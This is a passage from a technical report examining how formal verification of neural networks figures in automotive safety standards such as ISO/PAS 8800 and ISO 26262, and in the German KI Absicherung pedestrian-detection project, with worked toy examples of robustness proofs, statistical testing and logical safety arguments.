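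According to the same summary, AI systems rely mostly on indirect verification, and developers design them for good average performance, which is not enough to cover rare but dangerous cases. Both points favour robustness proofs. A proof is unusually direct evidence because it concerns the trained network itself, and it covers rare cases as well as common ones, though only within the stated set. On numerical targets, 陳 reports that a company has to justify the metrics it chooses, for example by past experience with a product, industry consensus or an analysis of the system.

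### A stop sign in the fog

Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network that reads traffic signs from camera images. An analysis of the vehicle first gives a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From this limit, the camera's frame rate, the car's possible speed and its braking performance, engineers derive a requirement that the network correctly detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and set a maximum position error of 1.2 metres.

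The next step translates these into requirements that engineers can use to build and check a network. The network needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score combines how many of the signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit the signs. A robustness requirement then extends the same score to the following conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
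|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscured part of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

These requirements tolerate some failures, so a verifier cannot show whether a network meets them by finding one foggy image with a missed stop sign or by producing a proof for one image. The natural evidence is a measurement over many images, because the score is a statistic.

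That measurement is also demanding, because the table allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The use case starts from about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or roughly 1,200 per type, so there would be less than one image per type for each combination even if the images were spread evenly. Some combinations may not occur in practice, and Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. The evidence then partly depends on how closely the synthetic weather resembles real weather.

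Formal verification appears in section 5.3 of the use case, on verifying the AI component. Fog is particularly challenging for this car's sensors, so the engineers look for the level of fog at which the network stops meeting its requirements. They use DeepCert, a method that according to Hawkins provides "test and formal verification evidence". They simulate fog with artificial haze, and the selected network keeps its score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

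Haze suits formal verification unusually well, because a single number can describe it. A simple model blends the image with white. If t is the haze level, each brightness x becomes (1 − t)x + t. For the toy detector, with a figure of brightness 0.8 and a background of 0.3, the two inputs become 0.8 + 0.2t and 0.3 + 0.7t. The contrast h₁ is then 0.5 − 0.5t, the glare h₂ is 0.1 + 0.9t, and the margin is

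m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.1 = 0.3 − 1.4t.

This proves that the detector finds the pedestrian at every haze level below 3/14, or about 0.21. Tests at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would show only that it passes the first three and fails the last. In a larger network, the margin can fall below zero and rise again between two tested levels, and a verifier would find this.

The reported result at 0.5 is an average score over a set of images, and Hawkins does not attribute it to either the testing or the formal part of DeepCert. The method's original paper concerns image classifiers, whereas this network has to locate signs as well as label them. The result therefore does not prove that the network detects every sign at haze levels up to 0.5. The robustness requirement covers fog up to "high", so someone also has to establish which haze level counts as "high".

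The use case also shows why requirements need careful wording before verification. Where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this permits a network that detects a stop sign in 98% of frames without one. The requirement surely means that the network must avoid false detections more than 99% of the time. A human tester would understand that, but a verifier checks the formula as written. 陳 includes imprecise safety requirements among the challenges of verification.

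DeepCert shows that a company can use formal verification within ISO/PAS 8800, and that an expert on safety arguments thought it useful. But Hawkins chose it for only one condition in one example, and none of the restated requirements makes it mandatory.

### Where the document could name formal verification

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) also exists as a draft of August 2024, whose contents list includes the subheadings of the annexes. Together with the published contents list, it shows where a reader would expect to find formal verification:

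| Part of the document | Published heading | What public material adds |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | General requirements | Hawkins's account, which does not name formal verification |
| 12.5.2 | AI component testing | heading only |
| 12.5.3 | Methods for testing the AI component | heading only |
| Annex B | Example assurance argument structure for an AI system | draft subheadings on an argument pattern for supervised learning |
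| Annex C | ISO 26262 gap analysis for ML | draft subheadings on tailoring Parts 4 and 6 of ISO 26262 |
| Annex D | Detailed considerations on safety-related properties of AI systems | heading only |
| Annex G | Architectural and development measures for AI systems | draft subheadings on measures such as robust learning |

None of these headings or subheadings contains the words "formal verification", but it is unconfirmed whether the text of Clause 12 or these four annexes mentions it. Section 12.5.3 is about two pages long, enough for a list of methods that could include proofs.

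The answer matters less for the annexes, because all eight are informative. A mention there could still influence practice, since engineers often copy examples. For instance, the draft subheadings of Annex B refer to "assurance claim points", which mark places in an argument where the company gives extra reasons to trust an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. A company that relied on a proof could use one to explain why it trusts the verifier, which relates to Clause 15 on software tools.

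O'Brien quotes Note 1 to 12.3.3, according to which analysing requirements for machine learning relies on statistical tests of safety-relevant performance. This appears at first to favour statistics over proofs.

The note's position suggests a narrower meaning. In Hawkins's account, the third verification requirement concerns how to derive test cases, and the first method listed is "analysis of the requirements". If Hawkins follows ISO's order, the note explains how that method works for a trained network, so it describes how to design tests and does not rule out other evidence. A note also cannot contain a requirement.

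In the introduction, ISO also refers readers to other documents from the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI for more guidance on safety-related properties. One of its two examples is ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, the robustness overview that presents formal methods as one of several options. ISO does not mention ISO/IEC 24029-2 there, although it had published that standard on formal methods the year before.

The omission is weak evidence because ISO calls these documents examples. The public preview ends before the bibliography, so whether ISO/IEC 24029-2 is listed there remains unconfirmed. An entry there would only point readers to the standard. A normative reference in Clause 2 would matter more, but the preview does not include that list either.

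### Seven kinds of test and a battery

Engineers who have applied ISO/PAS 8800 mostly write about tests. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) reject both inspection and formal methods as ways to determine whether most AI models fulfil the safety requirements, because they consider the models too opaque. They work at RISE, a Swedish research institute, and combine ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 to assess an AI component in an electric car.

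They recommend combining traditional safety tests with methods aimed at AI, and give seven examples:

- searches that use the model's gradients to generate test cases
- statistical testing of measures such as precision, with a confidence interval
- test cases designed by experts or based on reviews of the model and its data
- robustness testing with noise or other disturbances
- techniques that help to explain the model's decisions
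- cross-validation, which repeats training and testing on different divisions of the data
- sampling aimed at regions where errors are more likely.

None of these is formal verification. The first is the closest because it also analyses the network's mathematics, but it can only find counterexamples, not prove that there are none.

The claim about formal methods is too strong if it covers every property in a safety requirement. A verifier can work from a network's parameters and a precise property, even if no person understands how the network works. α,β-CROWN, for example, proved local robustness for about two thirds of 10,000 photographs on a network as opaque as most. The claim is much more plausible for a complete requirement such as "detect every pedestrian", which nobody can express in pixel values. Skoglund and colleagues cite no clause of ISO/PAS 8800 for the claim, so it is evidence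 of how some safety engineers think, not of what the document contains.

The case study is a network that estimates how full a car battery is. The network has a memory and makes each estimate from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. An estimate that is too low is the most dangerous error, because the car may then overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. A simpler, non-AI component monitors voltage and temperature and can block the network's output.

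To test robustness, Skoglund and colleagues took recorded battery data and fixed a single bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge. They tested both values for 62 of the 64 bits in each of three inputs, a total of 372 faults. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, yet these temperature faults changed the estimates least, so the size of a distortion did not reliably predict its effect.

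The eleventh bit, for example, helps set the scale of each input, which lies between 0 and 1. Fixing this bit at 1 does not change values above 0.5, where it is already 1, but multiplies values between 0.25 and 0.5 by four, so a voltage input of 0.4 becomes 1.6. This explains why the fault became visible only when the battery was below about 44% charge. A simple range check would catch an input of 1.6, which supports Skoglund and colleagues' conclusion that the monitor should detect such faults.

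A proof would add nothing about these 372 faults on the recorded data, because the tests covered all of them. It could add evidence about other discharges or about the small errors of an ordinary sensor. The property to prove would be easier to state than for a camera, because the inputs have clear physical meanings. For example, it could require that a voltage error within the sensor's tolerance never changes the estimate by more than five percentage points. Proving this would be difficult, because each estimate depends on 900 numbers and 300 repeated calculation steps.

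*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, 2026) starts with a robustness requirement but still ends up using statistics. Its example is a network that decides whether a car is on a road where the driver may take both hands off the wheel. The network's accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 metres, the camera image is noisy or blurred, or there is light to moderate rain or fog.

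An engineer could try to prove that the decision stays the same for every position error up to 5 metres, because that set is clearly bounded, but "moderate rain" does not define such a set. Abbaspour and colleagues propose the same method for both kinds of requirement. They would measure all the requirements over many scenarios and compare the estimated risk with a target, such as at most one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the engineers tighten the requirements and measure again. Abbaspour and colleagues do not mention formal verification in their summary of verification under ISO/PAS 8800.

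The statistical methods that O’Brien recommends include one for predicting how a network will perform on different roads. The engineer measures the failure rate λ(x) in each context x, estimates how likely that context is in the intended operating domain O, written p(x), and adds up the products:

λ(O) = Σ λ(x) · p(x).

Suppose a detector fails on 1% of frames in dry daylight and 5% on rainy nights. If rainy nights make up 10% of driving and dry daylight the rest, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. If rainy nights make up 40%, it is 2.6%. Local proofs are hard to use in this calculation because they cover only the surroundings of a few photographs. A verifier would have to cover every possible image of a rainy night to show that the failure rate for rainy nights is zero.

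These readings are not yet established practice. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld found that some practitioners knew ISO/PAS 8800 but that companies mostly had no formal process for conforming to it, perhaps partly because no law requires them to. Most of the interviewees worked in Sweden, so practice elsewhere may differ.

### What ISO 26262-6 passes on

Formal verification was part of automotive safety standards long before ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 26262-6, the part on software, contains tables of methods with a grade for each ASIL. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain the grades in the 2011 edition:

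| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ++ | highly recommended for this ASIL |
| + | recommended for this ASIL |
| o | no recommendation for or against |

Graceful degradation, for example, is an error-handling method in which software gives up less important functions to protect the safety-critical ones. It has a "+" for ASIL A and B and a "++" for ASIL C and D.

Formal verification is one of eight methods in the 2011 table for verifying the design and implementation of a software unit, the smallest piece of software that engineers check separately. The others include inspection, semi-formal verification and static code analysis. Salay and Czarnecki reproduce this table without its grades, and ISO/PAS 8800 refers to the later 2018 edition, so the grade given to formal verification at each ASIL is unconfirmed for both editions. Even the highest grade is a recommendation, so being listed in the table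 would not by itself make formal verification an unconditional requirement.

It isn't obvious which row of the table covers a neural network verifier. Salay and Czarnecki discuss early proposals for proofs about trained models under "formal verification", but put a solver by Katz and colleagues, which checks properties of neural networks, under "static code analysis". The two rows may have different grades, so a company could reach different conclusions about the same tool depending on which row it chose.

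They also estimated how much of the 2011 edition still applies to machine learning, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. If engineers have a specification but cannot interpret the software, 97% of the weighted testing methods remain applicable, but only 26% of the verification methods. If they can interpret the software but have no specification, about half of each remains applicable. This helps explain why later authors turn to tests. A neural network that processes camera images usually has both problems, since engineers can neither interpret its parameters nor fully specify what a pedestrian looks like.

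The part of ISO 26262-6 that can be shown to carry over into ISO/PAS 8800 as a requirement also concerns tests. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires companies to derive test cases using best practices, including an appropriate combination of four methods from Clause 9 of the 2018 edition of ISO 26262-6. The methods are analysing the requirements, dividing inputs into classes that should behave alike, choosing values at the edges of the permitted range, and guessing where errors are likely. Hawkins mentions no requirement to use the table that lists formal verification.

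Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 could clarify how that table applies to networks. The draft annex had a section of about six pages called "ISO 26262-6:2018 Tailoring for ML". The annex's text is not public, so whether it keeps, drops or reinterprets the entry for formal verification is unconfirmed. Specialists could reasonably disagree about such a table. For example, O'Brien lists static code analysis among the techniques that are not directly applicable to typical AI models, because it is meant to check code against a coding standard, whereas Salay and Czarnecki see a way to adapt it.

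The draft introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 named Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262 as the sources of the clauses that the document tailors or extends for malfunctions. The published introduction refers only to "relevant clauses" of the series, so it does not support the claim that all of Part 6 applies to trained networks.

ISO 26262 still applies to the ordinary program code around a network and, as Skoglund and colleagues read the two documents, to any component of an AI system that isn't itself an AI model, such as their battery monitor. If a simple monitor can catch every dangerous failure of the network, the company can assign the strict safety requirements to the monitor. Engineers can then verify the monitor's few rules formally in the traditional way, and a proof about the network becomes less important. If the monitor misses some failures, some of those requirements still apply to the network.

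Grading by ASIL has a further weakness for AI, because the scale measures only the risk from malfunctions. Abbaspour and colleagues rate the unintended activation of hands-off driving as "QM", which means the risk is too low for any ASIL and ordinary quality management is enough. But their analysis under ISO 21448 finds a hazard in the same function, because the network may mistake a similar road for a nearby motorway and offer hands-off driving where it is unsafe. A table of grades from ASIL A to D contains no recommendation for such a network, even though a proof might be useful.

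Two related documents could still affect the status of formal verification. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives general guidance on AI in safety functions, and ISO adapted parts of its framework to road vehicles. As a Technical Report, it contains no requirements. ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving, was in preparation when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. ISO describes Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems, but this description does not establish whether the annex mentions formal verification.

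ISO/IEC TR 5469 may become more important. According to O'Brien, its content will become requirements in the next version of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives. If that version grades formal verification for neural networks, the road-vehicle committees can adopt or reject that grading when they revise their own documents.

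## What place formal verification had in KI Absicherung

ISO/PAS 8800 lets carmakers choose most of their own evidence. The participants in KI Absicherung had the same freedom when they developed a safety argument for a pedestrian detector between July 2019 and June 2022, before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. They knew about formal verification, but their published argument doesn't use it. Its evidence comes from tests, measurements and monitoring, and the participants' accounts of the argument report no mathematical proof about any of the project's networks.

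According to Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance*, the project grew out of a flagship initiative on autonomous and connected driving by the VDA, the German car industry association. *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021), a talk from Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD, put the budget at €41 million, including €19.2 million from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. Volkswagen led the project together with the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. Hüger counted 24 partners and Fraunhofer IKS 28, apparently because Fraunhofer IKS included the four external partners that the project summary *KI Absicherung* lists separately.

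The partners chose pedestrian detection at urban junctions as their example. According to *KI Absicherung*, the German Aerospace Center's final report (Gimm and Schicktanz, 2022), one group built neural-network detectors, and another produced synthetic street scenes in which every pedestrian's position was known exactly. Other teams collected methods for finding and reducing the networks' weaknesses, and assembled the results into an assurance argument.

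The partners wanted the industry to agree on this kind of argument. In *KI-Absicherung*, the supplier Valeo's final report, Nagel (2022) describes the goal as a "code of practice", meaning a workable approach that experts recognise. One work package dealt with standards bodies. Hüger's overview of standards includes a proposal for a new ISO document called "Road Vehicles: Safety & AI", which is almost the title of ISO/PAS 8800. The project therefore had a route into standardization, but this doesn't show that any clause of ISO/PAS 8800 came from it.

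### What "provable" meant

Gimm and Schicktanz's report gives the aim of KI Absicherung as making the safety of AI functions for automated driving "nachweisbar", which means demonstrable with evidence. A *Nachweis* can be a test record or a certificate, whereas a mathematical proof is a *Beweis*. Hüger's English version of the aim uses "verifiable". *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), an overview from the supplier Continental, uses "provable", which could easily suggest that the project was about mathematical proof.

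The final reports use *Nachweis* in this weaker sense. Gimm and Schicktanz write of an evidence-based *Nachweis* that a function meets defined quality criteria. The team responsible for the argument assumed from the start that an AI function is hard to defend as safe without additional measures around it. They developed an example of how to derive an argument and did not claim to fully demonstrate the safety of any actual pedestrian detector.

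Nagel expected some risk to remain and wanted engineers to be able to estimate it better. Fraunhofer IKS also considered it particularly important to show the remaining risks openly wherever the AI cannot fully meet its safety requirements. By contrast, once a verifier has proved that the toy detector finds the pedestrian throughout a domain, there are no exceptions left to estimate there.

### From a known weakness to evidence

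Blank, Hüger and colleagues (2022), in *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI*, summarise the project's method as identifying the insufficiencies of an AI function, making them measurable and mitigating them. Hüger goes through the steps for one insufficiency, the brittleness of neural networks:

1. **Concern:** small disturbances of the image can make the network fail.
2. **Requirement:** the network performs well even under reasonable disturbances. Engineers work out which ones are reasonable from the operational design domain, the data and the sensor's specifications.
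3. **Metric:** performance on corrupted images.
4. **Measure:** for example AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered versions of an image.
5. **Evidence:** the metric shows that the measure works.

AugMix was tested on 14 kinds of realistic corruption that were absent from the network's training. This is a sensible precaution, because a network that handles only the disturbances it was trained on may fail on others.

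Robustness in this chain differs from the local robustness that verifiers prove. Suppose a detector finds 92% of pedestrians in clear images and 90% in the same images with artificial rain. If the requirement is 90%, the detector is robust in the project's sense. But it misses some pedestrians in the rainy images that it found in the clear ones, and a verifier whose input set included those rainy images would report each of these misses as a counterexample.

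Another measure in Hüger's talk protects the network against tiny changes to an image that an attacker has calculated to mislead it. These changes are invisible in the image but leave strong traces in its frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns that make it up. A program converts each image into frequencies, multiplies them by a filter calculated in advance, converts the result back and passes it to the network. Hüger reports that the traces did not depend on the type of image or attack. This evidence comes only from attacks that people have tried, and a new attack may get past the filter.

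A proof could rule this out for all changes up to a given size. The large network behind the filter would make such a proof difficult. The filter itself would hardly complicate it, because converting an image to frequencies, multiplying by fixed numbers and converting back are all linear operations.

The fullest account of how results entered the safety argument is in the project's open-access book, *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*, edited by Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben (2022). Its chapter on safety assurance, by Burton, Hellert and colleagues, describes "evidence workstreams", small teams of people who otherwise work apart. A method developer implements a measure against a known weakness, a test engineer designs a test of its effectiveness, a data engineer checks whether there are enough data for a statistically significant result, and a safety engineer judges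 whether the result is valid evidence. If the measure works, it goes into the system and the test results go into the assurance argument. Otherwise the team combines it with other measures or chooses a new one, and tests again.

The chapter's example of what such evidence has to support is a "safety contract" for a pedestrian detector. The contract assumes that pedestrians are between 50 and 250 cm tall and between 3 and 50 metres away. If so, the detector has to find every pedestrian who is less than half hidden, with a position error of at most 20 cm and a confidence of at least 70%. Burton and colleagues consider it infeasible to always meet such a contract, so they add a criterion that allows some failures. For example, 95% of inputs might have to produce a correct detection with sufficient confidence, with the remaining errors spread evenly over all scenarios.

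They divide the evidence for meeting the contract into four categories:

- measured failure rates
- evaluations of particular insufficiencies, such as brittleness
- evidence that measures taken during design are effective
- evidence that measures taken during operation are effective.

The chapter has no separate category for proofs, but a proof could fit into the existing ones. Burton and colleagues concede that measured failure rates alone are unlikely to give a statistically relevant estimate, because networks behave non-linearly and engineers can test only a limited number of samples. Other evidence has to justify extrapolating from the tested images to the rest. A local robustness proof does this for images very close to a tested one, so it would belong with the evaluations of brittleness. For brittleness, the chapter instead presents test results under noise, blur, colour shifts and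 simulated weather.

### Where proofs came closest

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety, is the KI Absicherung publication most likely to cover formal verification. It forms the first part of the project's book and has 41 authors from 16 organisations, including Volkswagen, BMW, Bosch and Continental.

In the introduction, Houben and colleagues announce a chapter on "attempts to reach formal verification", but the chapter is mostly about testing. Schwalbe explains in its opening that it is difficult to assess by hand what each processing step in a network contributes to the result. This is a good reason to drop manual inspection, but not to drop automatic verification.

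The chapter's section on "formal testing" covers tests with formally verifiable steps and "verification in the local vicinity of test samples". For images, Houben and colleagues consider local testing around valid samples "usually more practical than fully formal verification". They point out that a safety property needs to hold only for real images, which are a tiny and unknown part of all possible pixel combinations.

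This is a strong argument against proving a property for every possible input, but a much weaker one against local proofs, which cover only inputs close to a real photograph. Such proofs fit the survey's definition of formal testing, so Houben and colleagues' preference for local methods is compatible with using a verifier.

They discuss proof itself in a few sentences that refer to outside research, such as methods that use SMT solvers. They write that the user has to describe the input set and the property formally, which is hard for something like the content of an image, and that proof methods usually have to trade computing time against precision or completeness.

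Houben and colleagues cite a less obvious example in the survey's section on unusual inputs, a method that can guarantee low confidence on inputs unlike the training data. This is useful in a car because a network that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object is more dangerous than one that signals doubt. But the guarantee depends on a simplified statistical model of the data, with strong assumptions about its parameters, and the model may work poorly on inputs made up of many numbers, such as camera images.

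Outside the survey, the closest candidate for formal verification comes from the research institute fortiss. Its project page, *KI Absicherung*, lists a mechanism that measures how networks react to disturbed inputs and computes the largest disturbance at which the detections are still correct. Finding that largest disturbance is the open-ended question from ISO/IEC 24029-2, and the answer for the toy detector was 0.15.

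Whether this was formal verification depends on how fortiss computed the maximum, which it does not state. A search for failures might find one in the toy detector at a disturbance of 0.16, which shows that the tolerance is below 0.16. The tolerance could still be 0.05 if the search missed a failure closer to the original scene. A verifier might prove that there is no failure up to 0.14, which gives a safe lower limit that a search cannot provide.

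| Candidate | Property | Inputs covered | Reported outcome | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-based proofs, cited by Houben and colleagues | any property that the user can state formally | any set that the user can describe formally | outside research only | image content is hard to describe formally; speed competes with precision |
| Guaranteed low confidence, cited by Houben and colleagues | low confidence | inputs unlike the training data | outside research only | strong assumptions; may suffer with many-valued inputs |
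| Concolic testing, cited by Houben and colleagues | depends on the test | images within a set distance of a given image | new test images, no proof | costly; may not reach its coverage goal |
| Largest tolerable disturbance, from fortiss | detections stay correct | disturbed inputs | no figure published on the project page | none given |

The table includes concolic testing because it typically uses a solver. Concolic testing runs a program on an actual input, then solves constraints to find another input that exercises a part of the program not yet covered. That input becomes a new test case, so the method produces better tests rather than a proof.

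None of the four entries names a network from the project, and the rest of the book doesn't appear to report formal verification of one either. Its second part has 14 chapters, on subjects such as synthetic data, confidence, attacks and unknown objects, and the editors' summaries of them mention no solver or proof. Nagel counts 147 results in the project, with different levels of confidentiality, so a partner may have run a verifier without publishing the outcome. Any such outcome is not part of the argument that Burton and colleagues published.

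Nagel's report also gives an example of how the partners weighed evidence for robustness. They applied Dempster-Shafer theory to a simplified argument that a network is robust. The theory assigns degrees of belief to a claim and keeps "not known" separate from "false". It suits test results, which support a claim more or less strongly. A verifier's proof would settle the precise property it covers, but there would still be doubt about whether the tool is correct and the property is the right one.

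### The evidence that carried the argument

Testing had the largest role. Besides the effectiveness tests in the workstreams, the project had separate work packages for test methods and for a test strategy and plan. According to Gimm and Schicktanz, the strategy and plan can serve as a starting point for releasing AI-based perception functions as products. None of the work packages they list is devoted to proofs.

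fortiss also developed a framework for coverage-guided fuzz testing, to test the robustness of network components. A fuzz tester repeatedly alters existing inputs to generate new ones. A coverage measure guides it towards inputs that exercise parts of the network that earlier tests left inactive. This is more systematic than altering images at random, and it can find failures that nobody thought to look for.

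However, full coverage can still leave failures undetected. The toy detector has two ReLUs, and the original scene, with brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.3, activates both, so one successful test covers every neuron. The scene (0.6, 0.5), in which the detector misses the pedestrian, activates the same two ReLUs, so a tester guided by this measure has no reason to look for it. More refined measures would do better, but Houben and colleagues warn that fuzz and concolic tests are also resource-intensive, and that neither is sure to reach its coverage goal.

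Coverage can also refer to the data. fortiss worked on metrics for how complete test datasets are. Another team described the possible scenes at a junction in terms of road users, weather, objects and light, and turned this description into an ontology, a structured vocabulary that a computer can process. The ontology resembles a domain in ISO/IEC 24029-2.

The ontology describes the scene, whereas a verifier needs a set of pixel values, so the ontology does not supply the formal description of inputs that Houben and colleagues found missing for proofs. A tester can use "a pedestrian in light rain at dusk" to decide which images to produce, or to discover that a dataset has none. To use it in a proof, an engineer would need a trustworthy formula covering every image that such a scene could produce.

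The survey has a six-section chapter on uncertainty estimation and far less on proofs. Hüger's example is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times on the same image, randomly switching off some neurons each time. If the network's confidence that there is a pedestrian stays between 0.88 and 0.92, it is fairly certain. If the confidence varies between 0.3 and 0.95, the car should rely on another sensor or slow down.

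Unlike a proof made in advance for selected photographs, this can work while the car is driving and on images that no engineer foresaw. It provides no guarantee, though, because a network can be consistently wrong. Burton and colleagues therefore require rigorous tests of the assumption that uncertainty rises when conditions differ from those the network was trained on.

They also describe a tool for exploring a network's errors. Analysts used it to plot the height of each pedestrian in the image against how well the network's detection matched the true outline. Taller pedestrians generally did better, but some tall ones had poor scores. When the analysts opened these images, they found that several of the "pedestrians" were riding bicycles, something a robustness proof would probably have missed.

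A local robustness verifier could have proved that the network's output for such a cyclist was stable. This would have meant that the network consistently failed to recognise the cyclist, but an engineer who looked only at the share of stable images would have counted it as a success.

### The case for many methods

The cyclist example illustrates the project's main reason for using a broad set of methods. Houben and colleagues observe that most safety mechanisms address only one insufficiency, and conclude that a complete safety argument will often need a variety of them. According to Hüger, the partners were developing and evaluating about 80 mechanisms by September 2021.

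Schwalbe's overview groups the methods by the concern they address, what they change and when engineers apply them. Its twelve concerns include brittleness, unreliable confidence, wrong labels, unrepresentative data, gradual changes in the world and unknown behaviour in rare critical situations. Of these, a local robustness proof directly addresses only brittleness. Verifiers can prove other properties, but no proof about a network can show that the test images have correct labels.

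In this overview, Schwalbe lists formal verification among the methods for checking a finished network, next to formal testing and explanation methods. It can find counterexamples, determine the range in which a property is valid, or calculate the set of outputs that a network can reach. The techniques are much the same as those in ISO/IEC 24029-2. The overview gives no example of formal verification applied to a pedestrian detector.

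Schwalbe's detailed example tests a network against a logical formula: wherever there is a head, there must be a person. Engineers first work out how the network represents heads internally, even though its only task is to find persons. They then run it on new images and look for places where it registers a head but reports no person. Each such place suggests an error, and finding it doesn't require a human label. Because the test covers only a sample of images, it doesn't prove that the network always follows the rule.

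Schwalbe also sets conditions for any method used to provide evidence. It must measure what the argument needs, it must be known to work, and engineers must apply it correctly. Testing does not meet these conditions automatically, since a performance claim also needs suitable metrics, representative data and statistical significance. For formal verification, the company would need a safety-relevant property and a tool it can trust.

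### Why the participants left proofs out

The project's publications contain no official decision to exclude formal verification, but several participants explain why they found it difficult. Their most convincing reason is the lack of a specification, which faster verifiers would not fix. Houben and colleagues point out that machine learning usually solves problems for which nobody can write a formal specification, and that even partial requirements, such as which disturbances to consider, are hard to identify.

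The objection that formal verification takes too much computation was reasonable in 2021, but it depends on how efficient the verifiers are. Houben and colleagues took their account of proof methods from a survey published in 2019, and verifiers have improved since then.

The participants also refer to the opacity of neural networks. Burton and colleagues call it a "massive limitation for systematic testing or formal verification", so they did not see it as a reason to prefer tests. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an article about the same kind of detector, concludes that nobody can ever fully guarantee that such a black box works correctly. Like Skoglund and colleagues' objection to formal methods, this conclusion is plausible for the whole task of finding pedestrians but too pessimistic for a narrow property.

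The same Fraunhofer article lists a "formal argumentation logic for proof of safety" among the methods under development. "Formal" here describes the reasoning that connects the pieces of evidence, so even a flawless argument can rest entirely on test results. Later German work pursued this formal approach to safety arguments further.

Two dissertations on pedestrian detection by researchers close to the project come to similar conclusions. Gauerhof is linked to the project only indirectly, as a co-author of one of the papers from which it took its list of safety concerns. In *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, Gauerhof (2024) acknowledges that some approaches provide proofs through formal verification, but considers this still challenging for perception, partly because a thorough specification is difficult to write. The traffic environment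 is complex and changes over time, so even a good specification may become outdated.

Gauerhof's own contributions include two methods for detecting anomalies, one for noise that distorts the data and one for inputs unlike the training data. They complement good training data by monitoring the network's inputs after training. A robustness proof could show how much noise the network tolerates, but not whether the camera is currently producing more than that.

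*Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025), a dissertation by a co-author of the project's survey, describes KI Absicherung as an attempt to formulate a safety argument for pedestrian detection. It opens with a robustness failure in which a modern detector no longer finds the pedestrian directly in front of the car after scattered black and white pixels are added to the street scene.

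Feifel responds by changing how the network is built. The new detector recognises body parts such as heads and legs, and a person can check whether these support its detection of a pedestrian. The evidence consists of detection metrics focused on safety-critical pedestrians and "assurance metrics" that quantify how much this interpretability contributes to safety.

According to Feifel, evidence must be quantifiable and therefore based on metrics. Formal verification could still qualify, because a verifier can also supply numbers, such as the largest disturbance for which it can prove that a pedestrian in front of the car stays detected.

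## German work that applies formal logic to the safety argument

A proof can also concern the safety argument itself. Suppose a carmaker claims that its car brakes for every pedestrian in scenes close to (0.8, 0.3), where the toy detector was provably stable. The argument has two premises: the detector finds the pedestrian in all these scenes, and the car brakes whenever the detector finds one. A verifier can prove the first premise by calculating with the network. If the carmaker leaves out the second, the claim no longer follows, although the proof about the network is still correct.

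Formal logic can show whether a claim in a safety argument follows from its premises, and a program called a theorem prover can check the reasoning without access to the neural network. Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS have published work of this kind since 2021. Readers can easily confuse it with verification of the network itself, because people call both "formal".

### Boxes that miss part of a pedestrian

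Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, start from a common weakness of object detectors, which sometimes draw too small a rectangular box around a pedestrian. If the motion planner treats everything outside the box as free road, the car may hit the part of the pedestrian that sticks out.

Developers usually score a box by its intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Cheng and colleagues point out that a box with a higher IoU isn't necessarily safer. If a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide, a box of the right height that covers only 32 of those pixels has an IoU of 0.8 but leaves out a fifth of the pedestrian. A box of the same height that is 80 pixels wide and covers the whole pedestrian has an IoU of only 0.5, but a planner that keeps the car out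 of this box will keep it from hitting the pedestrian.

They therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. They add a post-processor, a small program that enlarges every predicted box, instead of retraining the network. They measure how much each predicted box in the training images would have to grow in width and height to contain its label, and use the largest values as the enlargement factors. In their illustration with three boxes, the largest values are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, so the post-processor applies these two factors to every box.

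The Bavarian economics ministry paid for this work through a project to expand Fraunhofer IKS, according to the publication record for the 2022 workshop version by Cheng and colleagues. The work was not a KI Absicherung result, although Fraunhofer IKS was a partner in KI Absicherung and Burton co-wrote the safety assurance chapter of that project's book.

### The missing premise

The first version of their safety argument looks complete. The enlarged boxes cover every label in the training data, and the training data faithfully represent the operational design domain (ODD), so the boxes cover every pedestrian in the ODD.

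Cheng and colleagues then translated these statements into logic. For an image d, let N(d) be the box that the network predicts, L(d) the label and P(d) the area that the pedestrian really occupies. Let E stand for the enlargement. The claim is:

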